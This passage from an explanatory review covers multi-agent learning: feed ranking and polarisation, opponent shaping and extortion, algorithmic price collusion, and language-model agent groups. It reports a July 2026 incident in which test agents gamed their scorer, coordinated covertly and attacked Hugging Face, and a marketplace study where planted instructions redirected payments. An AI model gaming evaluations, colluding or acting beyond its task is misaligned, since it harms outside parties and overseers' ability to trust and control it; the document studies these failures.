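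Other methods have larger effects at first. A review of experiments that tried to reduce polarisation, often through a single exercise or conversation, found an average change of 5.4 points. But these effects tend to fade, and someone has to reach each person separately, whereas a platform can change its ranking for everyone and leave the change in place. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge describe the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and potentially compounding. The experiment provides evidence of effects over several months, but it cannot show that they would be permanent or grow.

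The researchers also expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings, partly because the extension did not work on phones, where most social media use happens. Less polarised users might also share posts that are less divisive with their friends, an effect that an experiment on a small fraction of users cannot measure. Politicians and journalists might write less divisively if divisive posts reached fewer people.

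These predictions are reasonable but untested, and adaptation could also weaken the effect. Once a ranking promotes posts that sound compassionate or curious, people who want attention can imitate that style to rank higher. A trial across a whole platform could show which kind of adaptation has the larger effect.

Stray and colleagues cite research linking affective polarisation to political intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other researchers find little evidence for some of these links. In their own experiment, affective polarisation fell without a detectable change in support for partisan violence. The direct evidence of benefit is therefore limited to how people feel about the parties and how much they trust others.

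### Engagement and what users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in a chronological feed. The ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards the other political party. According to Stray and colleagues' summary of the findings, users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political posts it recommended, and they did not prefer these to the political posts in the chronological feed. If engagement is a poor guide to what users value, a platform could ask them instead.

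Milli and colleagues also examined ranking posts by users' stated preferences. Anger and partisan hostility decreased, but the feed could favour posts that agreed with users' existing views. For example, suppose a user rejects both an insulting post and a polite one from the other party, and asks for more posts from her own side. A ranking that follows her answers will remove the polite disagreement along with the insult.

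In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the Add News ranking had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, but also the largest reported decline in users' experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that the added news may have upset users or displaced posts they valued. A platform that kept only the rankings its users rated highly would probably have dropped Add News.

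## Learning algorithms that adapt to one another

A learning system may interact with other systems that are also learning. For example, a shop's pricing software learns from sales that depend partly on rivals' prices, and the rivals may be using similar software. Each update to one system then changes the problem that the others face. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain that behaviour that used to work may stop working because the other systems have changed. They add that if the systems do settle into an equilibrium, in which none gains by changing its own behaviour alone, the result may be bad for all of them.

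### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table uses the scores from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with the first player's score given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
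| First player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average score is therefore

−2 − p + 2q

Suppose both learners start by cooperating half the time, which gives each an average score of −1.5. If only one learner cut its cooperation to 40%, its score would rise to −1.4. But both make the same change, so both scores fall to −1.6. Further updates reduce cooperation until both always defect and score −2.

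When the game repeats, players can respond to earlier moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating with such a player loses 1 point now but gains 2 in the next round. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium if players care enough about future rounds, and it gives each player −1 per round. But constant defection is an equilibrium too. When Foerster and colleagues let learners base each move on the previous round, pairs of ordinary learners still averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

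In other games, learners may never settle. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player mostly shows heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then learns to show tails, which gives the second a reason to switch to heads. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, and ordinary learners in the experiment did not converge to it.

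### Anticipating the other learner's update

An ordinary learner treats the other player as fixed. With opponent shaping, a learner also takes account of how its behaviour affects what the other player learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two learners' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. An ordinary first learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead increases its score after the other's expected update:

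V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (slope of V₂ as θ₂ changes)

Here η is the size of the other learner's step. For small steps, LOLA adds one term to the slope that an ordinary learner follows:

η × (effect of θ₂ on V₁) × (effect of θ₁ on the slope of V₂)

A simple case shows what this term does. Suppose the first player always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation with probability r. The second player cooperates with probability q, whatever happened before. In the long run, their average scores are

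V₁ = −2 − rq + 2q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2rq

The slope of V₂ as q changes is 2r − 1, so the second player learns to cooperate more if r is above one half and less if it is below. An ordinary first learner always reduces r, because it treats q as fixed and loses points by returning cooperation. LOLA adds η × (2 − r) × 2 to the first learner's slope. If r is 0.4, q is 0.5 and η is 0.2, the ordinary slope is −0.5 and the extra term is +0.64. The LOLA learner therefore increases r, and once r passes one half, the second player starts learning to cooperate.

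A player can also use this influence to exploit the other. If the first player keeps r at 0.55, the second still scores more by cooperating more, so it eventually cooperates all the time. The first player then averages −0.55 and the second −1.9, whereas both would average −1 if the first always cooperated in return. Researchers call this kind of one-sided bargain extortion.

Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma:

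| Pair | First learner's score | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The ordinary learner did better against LOLA than against another ordinary learner, although LOLA gained more. Switching to LOLA improved a learner's results whichever method the other learner used. In matching pennies, pairs of LOLA learners nearly always settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability.

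These results relied on exact knowledge of the other learner. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in a game where two players collect coloured coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. When LOLA learners had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA also assumes the other side is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both sides use LOLA.

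### Shaping in recent experiments

In later methods, shaping develops through training, without a built-in formula for the other agent's update. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they had, so they learned to infer it and adapt during the game.

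This adaptability made the agents vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze one adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort cooperation from it. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. This result required variety in training. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting against each other, as did agents that were given information identifying their opponent.

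Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to find a learning rule. After each 20-round match, a neural network uses the agent's record to update the agent's strategy. An outer training process adjusts the network to increase the agent's reward over many matches. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary opponent was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the opponent cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The agent had therefore induced the cooperation it exploited by changing its strategy over the matches.

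Two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. However, when copies met during training, the researchers gave each the average of their rewards, which directly favours cooperation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a learned rule can exploit an ordinary learner more strongly than the claim that self-interest alone leads such rules to cooperate.

Language models can also shape one another's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, on repeated games. One copy updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated several times, so its training rewarded lasting influence on the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each earned 1 point per round, whereas the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The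 opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so this result depends on a serious failure in the opponent's learning.

In a stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can safely catch a less valuable hare alone. Ordinary pairs averaged 1.30 points per player because 90% of the pairs settled on hares. In pairs with a shaper, both players earned 3.96. Shaping helped both players when their interests matched, but the models could only choose between two moves and could not negotiate.

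Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, included communication in their game "Trust-and-Split". Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands together determine which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how to divide the coins. Their total gain is highest if they are honest about their hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

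Ordinary reinforcement learning led every model tested to make greedy proposals. In one experiment, a small model trained against the larger GPT-OSS-120B sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

The researchers' alternative, Advantage Alignment, adjusts training according to how well the agent has recently been doing. If it has done better than expected, training favours actions that also help the other player. If it has done worse, training favours actions that hurt the other player. This produces something like tit-for-tat. The table shows average rewards per round:

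| Training method | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training agents on the sum of all agents' rewards works best if every agent is trained this way, but it leaves them easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint gain to make agents harder to exploit. A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down and produced malformed text. During training, the method also needs information about the other player's rewards, which competing companies would be unlikely to share.

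### Algorithms that learn to set prices

Cooperation between sellers in a market can harm their customers. Competitors collude when they keep prices or other terms better for themselves than competition would allow. Antitrust policy usually targets explicit agreements, so software that learned to collude without one would be hard to deal with. Automated pricing is already common. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items were using it, according to a study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson.

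Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which sellers used Q-learning. This method keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each possible price in each situation, where a situation is a set of recent prices. After each period, it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

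The learning rate α sets how far each result moves the estimate, and δ sets the weight of future profit. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, an estimate of 1,000 rises only to 1,001 after a profit of 60 if the best next value is also 1,000. The software usually chooses the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one.

The experiment included 1,000 sessions for each group of settings. The sellers had no instructions to collude and could not communicate, but they typically reached prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. Prices fell as the number of sellers increased, but were still clearly above the competitive level with three or four sellers.

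A collusion index puts such results on a common scale:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means sellers earn competitive profits, and an index of 1 means they earn as much as if a single firm set all their prices. If competitive profit is 100 and monopoly profit is 150, an observed profit of 140 gives an index of (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.8.

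For economists, collusion also requires a way to keep prices high, usually by rewarding sellers who maintain them and punishing those who do not. Take two sellers with no costs, each of whom sells

100 − 2 × own price + rival's price

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 33.3 (competitive) | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Both charge 50 (monopoly) | 2,500 | 2,500 |
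| First charges 37.5, second charges 50 | 2,812 | 1,875 |

If both sellers charge 50, one can gain 312 by cutting its price to 37.5 for one period. But if the cut leads both to charge 33.3 for the next two periods, the seller that made the cut loses 278 in each, or 556 in total, so a seller that expects this price war does better to keep charging 50. Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms had learned such strategies. After one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time, and then prices gradually rose again.

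### High prices without punishment

Learning algorithms can also reach high prices without the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier simulations by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms without memory of past actions, which therefore could not punish each other, restricted output even more than firms with memory. The firms may simply have failed to learn the best strategy.

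Other research describes "collusion by mistake", in which pricing software ignores competitors when it estimates demand. In the two-seller example, suppose both prices have always risen and fallen together. Each seller's records then show sales falling by 1 unit for each unit increase in price, although sales would fall by 2 units if it raised its price alone. Software that relies on these records will set a price of 50. The collusion index is then 1, although neither seller can punish the other.

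Customers pay the same price in both cases, but its causes and stability differ. A mistaken seller that tried 37.5 on its own would discover the extra profit, and the high price could then fall. If its rival punished price cuts, the same trial would end in losses. The index alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but investigators could do so by forcing one simulated seller to cut its price and observing how its rival responds.

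### How far the simulations apply

The most obvious objection is that Q-learning is slow. Calvano and colleagues report that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. Software that changes prices once a day would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 periods, and software that changes them every minute would need about seven months. Prices started to rise much earlier, but the researchers accept that the time scale remains an open question.

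The simulated sellers experimented widely with prices for as long as they needed, but a real firm loses money whenever it tries a bad price. The researchers also fixed the pattern of experiments in advance, while a firm might stop or restart them as conditions changed.

The markets were also simple. In the basic version, two identical sellers faced constant costs and predictable demand. Prices stayed high when the researchers varied costs and demand and added uncertainty, but each seller still faced the same opponents until its behaviour settled. Little is known about the software that firms use, so it is hard to judge how well Q-learning represents it.

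### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing patterns typical of its use. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software became available.

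Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software when local competition was already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by company headquarters to predict each station's adoption, since those decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting pricing software increased profit margins only at gas stations with local competitors. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a working-paper version from the same year.

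A percentage rise in margins produces a much smaller percentage rise in the price drivers pay. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 28% increase in that margin would add about 2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price. The cost to each driver is modest, but the total across a country could be large.

The study gives good reason to think that pricing software can weaken competition outside simulations. It cannot show how, because the researchers did not observe the software. The stations' software might have learned to punish price cuts, or it might have estimated demand incorrectly in the way described above.

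### Language models that set prices

Language models could avoid the problem of slow learning because they have general abilities before they enter a market. A manager can give one the sales records and tell it in plain words to maximise profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which such agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

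These prices need a different explanation from those in the Q-learning simulations. A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets, while a language model's training data probably includes text about price wars and cartels. Piche and colleagues avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect" in their prisoner's dilemma because the models' training data probably included the game. A model could set a high price because of its training, before it has any information about its rivals' behaviour. Sellers who use the same model might also get similar advice.

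Collusion can occur without price-fixing. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and kept a memory of past rounds. The firms divided the markets between them by specialising, although they could not communicate directly. The review also cites research by Affonso (2026) on shopping agents, which are language models that buy things for people. Platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the agents' biases, and this harmed consumers without any agreement between the firms.

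### Several predictors and one population

Firms can also affect one another through predictions, even if they never respond to one another directly. In Hardt's stable-signal model, one firm's retraining settles down if the strength of its feedback, β, is below 1. If two firms' predictions influence the same outcome, the feedback adds up:

mean outcome = stable signal + β₁ × first prediction + β₂ × second prediction

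Suppose two news apps each predict how many thousand people will read a story on that app, and give the story more prominence if the prediction is high. Prominence on either app gets people talking, which brings readers to both. The signal is 10, and each app's prediction adds β = 0.6 times its value to the readership on both apps. If only one app made predictions, they would settle at 25. With both apps retraining, the predictions go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep growing as long as this formula holds, because the combined feedback is 1.2, which is greater than 1.

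The first app's engineers could easily misread this history. The prediction rose by 12 and then by 14.4, so with the method described earlier they would estimate their own feedback as 14.4 / 12 = 1.2, twice its true value. To separate their app's effect from the other app's, they would have to vary their predictions independently of the other app's predictions.

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023), by Meena Jagadeesan and others, shows that when services compete for users, data that allow more accurate predictions can leave users worse off overall. Bayes risk is the lowest error any predictor could achieve with the available data.

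Suppose three video services compete for 180 cooking fans and 120 chess fans. Each person chooses a service that recommends their favourite subject, and people divide evenly when several services suit them or none does. At first the services cannot tell the fans apart, so each recommends one subject to everyone. If all three chose cooking, each would have 100 users, but one could get 120 by switching to chess. The services therefore settle with two recommending cooking and one chess, and all 300 people find a service that suits them.

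New data then let every service divide people into two groups:

| | Cooking fans | Chess fans | What all three services recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 40 | Cooking |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | Chess |

In group A, each service gets about 67 users by recommending cooking, while a service that switched to chess would get only 40. In group B, each gets about 33 by recommending chess, while one that switched to cooking would get only 20. No service would gain users by switching to the minority's interest in either group, so 60 people no longer have a service that suits them. Yet every service has become more accurate, with each now right for about 80% of people, whereas before two were right for about 60% and the third for about 40%.

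The result depends on how many services compete and on whether people can find the one that suits them. With only two services, both would at first have recommended cooking to everyone, which suited 180 people. The new data would have raised that number to 240.

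## Groups of language-model agents

The pricing programs and video services in the previous section influenced one another only through prices, moves and market share. Language-model agents can also write to one another. An agent can ask for help, share a discovery or give an order, and the agent that reads the message may change its behavior immediately, without retraining.

Many members of a group of language-model agents may be copies of one model, because copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The agents can also act on real systems, for example by running programs or making payments.

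*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways such groups can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two delivery agents for one firm each leave a parcel for the other to collect. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when language models that set prices for rival firms keep those prices high.

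Making each agent loyal to its own user does not prevent these failures, because two loyal agents will still clash if their users want the same flat. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers nonetheless test their systems mostly in isolation. Hammond and colleagues also describe several risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to failure whatever the agents' exact goals.

### Conventions that nobody chose

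Agents that work together need conventions, such as a shared name for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group arrives at one. They repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. The instructions did not mention a group, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

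Most early games failed, but then one letter spread until every agent chose it. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups favoured some letters over others, although any letter would have served equally well. When the list included A, individual agents strongly preferred it from the start, and the group followed. But favourites also emerged when individual agents had no detectable preference. In one test, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier games chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third game, agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

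The bias toward M came from how the model responded after failing to match with both M and Q. An agent that had tried M first and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, but one that had tried Q first and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. An unbiased agent would have returned to its first choice equally often in both cases. Each extra choice of M then made M more likely to match in later games, so its lead grew.

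A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would have missed this bias. Hammond and colleagues call cases like this "network effects", where a small change in agents' properties or connections greatly changes the whole group's behaviour.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to a convention. They took groups that had settled on one letter and made some agents always choose the other. In a laboratory experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share required ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter even without committed agents. Where the threshold is low, an attacker who controls a few agents could change the conventions of a large group.

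### A simulated marketplace

Language-model agents that buy things can lose their users' money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which such agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one.

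Neither side began with all the facts. Customers' agents did not know every price or amenity, and businesses' agents did not know the customers' budgets. Such information asymmetries are another of Hammond and colleagues' risk factors, and conversation between agents is a cheap way to reduce them. The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $15 on average, so its value is $30. A customer who pays $12 at a restaurant with everything she asked for gains $18. If she pays $10 at one without the parking she needs, she loses $10.

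When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading companies' models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more as the list grew, but this did not improve its results.

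One likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first offer. Across the models, customers' agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, agents still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but a longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer is more likely to be a bad one.

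This habit would also change how businesses compete. A restaurant could gain more by replying a second sooner than by improving its food, and the fast businesses would be the ones to survive. Hammond and colleagues call such influences "selection pressures".

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

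All the customers and businesses were invented, and no agent learned from earlier purchases. In a real market, customers could leave bad reviews and businesses could learn which tricks worked, so the long-run effects might be smaller or larger.

### A preference for machine-written text

Businesses' descriptions can influence a model even when they contain no tricks. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025), language models chose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. They tended to choose the one described by a language model.

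A small comparison group of people preferred the machine-written descriptions less strongly than the models did, which suggests that greater clarity or persuasiveness does not fully explain the models' preference. If shopping agents share this preference, a shopkeeper who writes her own descriptions could lose sales to a competitor who pays for a model to write them. Her obvious response would be to use a model too, which would add to the machine-written text that later models learn from.

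### Reviewers that miss the same faults

People often use several agents to check one another's work, but this helps much less if the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents review a program before release, and each misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

Now suppose the reviewers are similar models that share a blind spot, so all three miss the same 10% of faults. Each misses one in nine of the other faults, independently, which again makes 20% in total. The chance that all three miss a fault is

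0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

| | Faults missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 |
| Two independent reviewers | 40 |
| Three independent reviewers | 8 |
| Three reviewers with a shared blind spot | 101 |

The three similar reviewers together miss more than twice as many faults as two independent ones, and adding more copies could never bring the number of missed faults below 100. A developer would have to compare the reviewers' mistakes to find the problem, because every reviewer, similar or independent, misses 20% of faults when tested alone. When one of the similar reviewers misses a fault, a second also misses it 56% of the time, compared with 20% for independent reviewers.

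Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Using reviewer models from several companies may therefore help less than it seems to.

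### Toy games and older models

These experiments may not reveal much about agents in use today. Ashery and colleagues caution that their results depend on the model, the prompt and the choice of conventions. They instructed each agent to maximise its points, which encourages matching. Conventions still formed when they varied the prompt, labels, memory length and group size. But the newest model they used dates from July 2024, and the threshold ranged from 2% to 67% across four models, which makes it hard to predict for another model.

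The marketplace results also varied between models, and the strongest models largely resisted fake awards and reviews. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its 44% loss may not reflect normal use. The preference for first offers is harder to dismiss because every model tested had it. Bansal and colleagues released their software, which lets other researchers repeat the experiment with models from 2026.

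Simple tests can also make agents look safer than they are. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Some of the most detailed evidence about groups of models from 2026 comes from an incident rather than a planned experiment.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

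In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

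About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The test contributed to the problem. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The agents' main aim was to fool the program that scored them. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not rely on these answers, because they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the answers would have earned full marks. Much of the agents' later work, including the attack, was largely an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

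Hundreds of agents discussed the scorer for days without correcting the mistake, which looks like a shared blind spot. Most were copies of one model, and they passed their conclusions on to newcomers, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

### How the agents coordinated

Groups on the board divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Conventions also emerged, as in the letter game. One agent set up a mailbox for replies, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time the practice spread.

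The agents also had to decide which messages to trust, a problem that Hammond and colleagues list as a risk factor. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published the keys needed to check signatures. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents could also veto one another's plans, but one agent proposed a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Other agents complained that someone had overwritten their work.

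By Hammond and colleagues' definitions, the incident as a whole was closest to collusion, because the agents cooperated where OpenAI did not want them to. The overwritten work and the rushed veto were examples of miscoordination within the incident.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. One warned a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". METR noticed no agents that benefited from others' work without doing a share of it. This is surprising, given how readily the agents in the previous section learned to be greedy when trained only on their own reward. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That training may explain their behaviour, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

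METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. This would be an example of "emergent agency", Hammond and colleagues' term for a group having abilities or goals that none of its members has. For instance, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer handles that answer. A group can learn this if one member submits an answer and arranges for the information to reach the others.

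The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined, although at least one refused. These figures cover only agents that used the board, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, so they don't show how often agents would behave this way in general.

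### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long, and could read only a small part themselves. They left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says these copies made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. METR found no sign that the copies lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

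OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

METR also could not tell how much of the agents' cooperation was useful and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. A large share of them, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish, and nobody knows what they would have achieved with more time.

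One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested a simpler interpretation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. METR's data partly support this. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 had sought information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 had mentioned helping other agents. Yet an agent that pursued only its own score would have had little reason to sacrifice its run for the group.

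An experiment could help separate these explanations, for instance by giving agents the same message board but only solvable tasks, or by mixing copies of several models. OpenAI says it has deactivated the model behind most of the activity and that even its own researchers can no longer use it, so researchers cannot run the experiment with that model.

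## Design goals for systems that influence people and each other

The systems in the earlier experiments mostly pursued engagement, approval, profit or a high test score. Researchers have proposed goals that account for a system's influence. These range from giving the system no reward for changing its users to having it serve everyone its actions affect. Most of the evidence for these goals comes from simulations.

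### Removing the incentive to change people

In a causal diagram of a recommender, arrows run from causes to effects. One chain of arrows links the recommendation to the reward, such as clicks, through the viewer's tastes. Another links the recommendation to the same reward through the viewer's loyalty to the service. The system can have an incentive to control the viewer's tastes only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through those tastes to its reward.

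Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the system as if the arrow from the recommendation to the tastes did not exist. Their path-specific objective scores an action a as

score(a) = E[reward after a, with tastes as they would have been after a default action]

The system still gets credit for clips that suit the viewer's existing tastes and for loyalty built through good service, but not for clicks that come from a change in the viewer's tastes.

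The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, and the objective doesn't reward it for helping the person out of the river.

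Farquhar and colleagues also used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, protecting users' interests in this way but letting the system build loyalty. Users' interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. Their interests still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

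The method is therefore safe only if actions that are not aimed at changing people seldom harm them, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. They add that stability fails if the content that most interests someone with a particular worldview also radicalises them. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend that content for its immediate appeal.

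### Penalising changes in preferences

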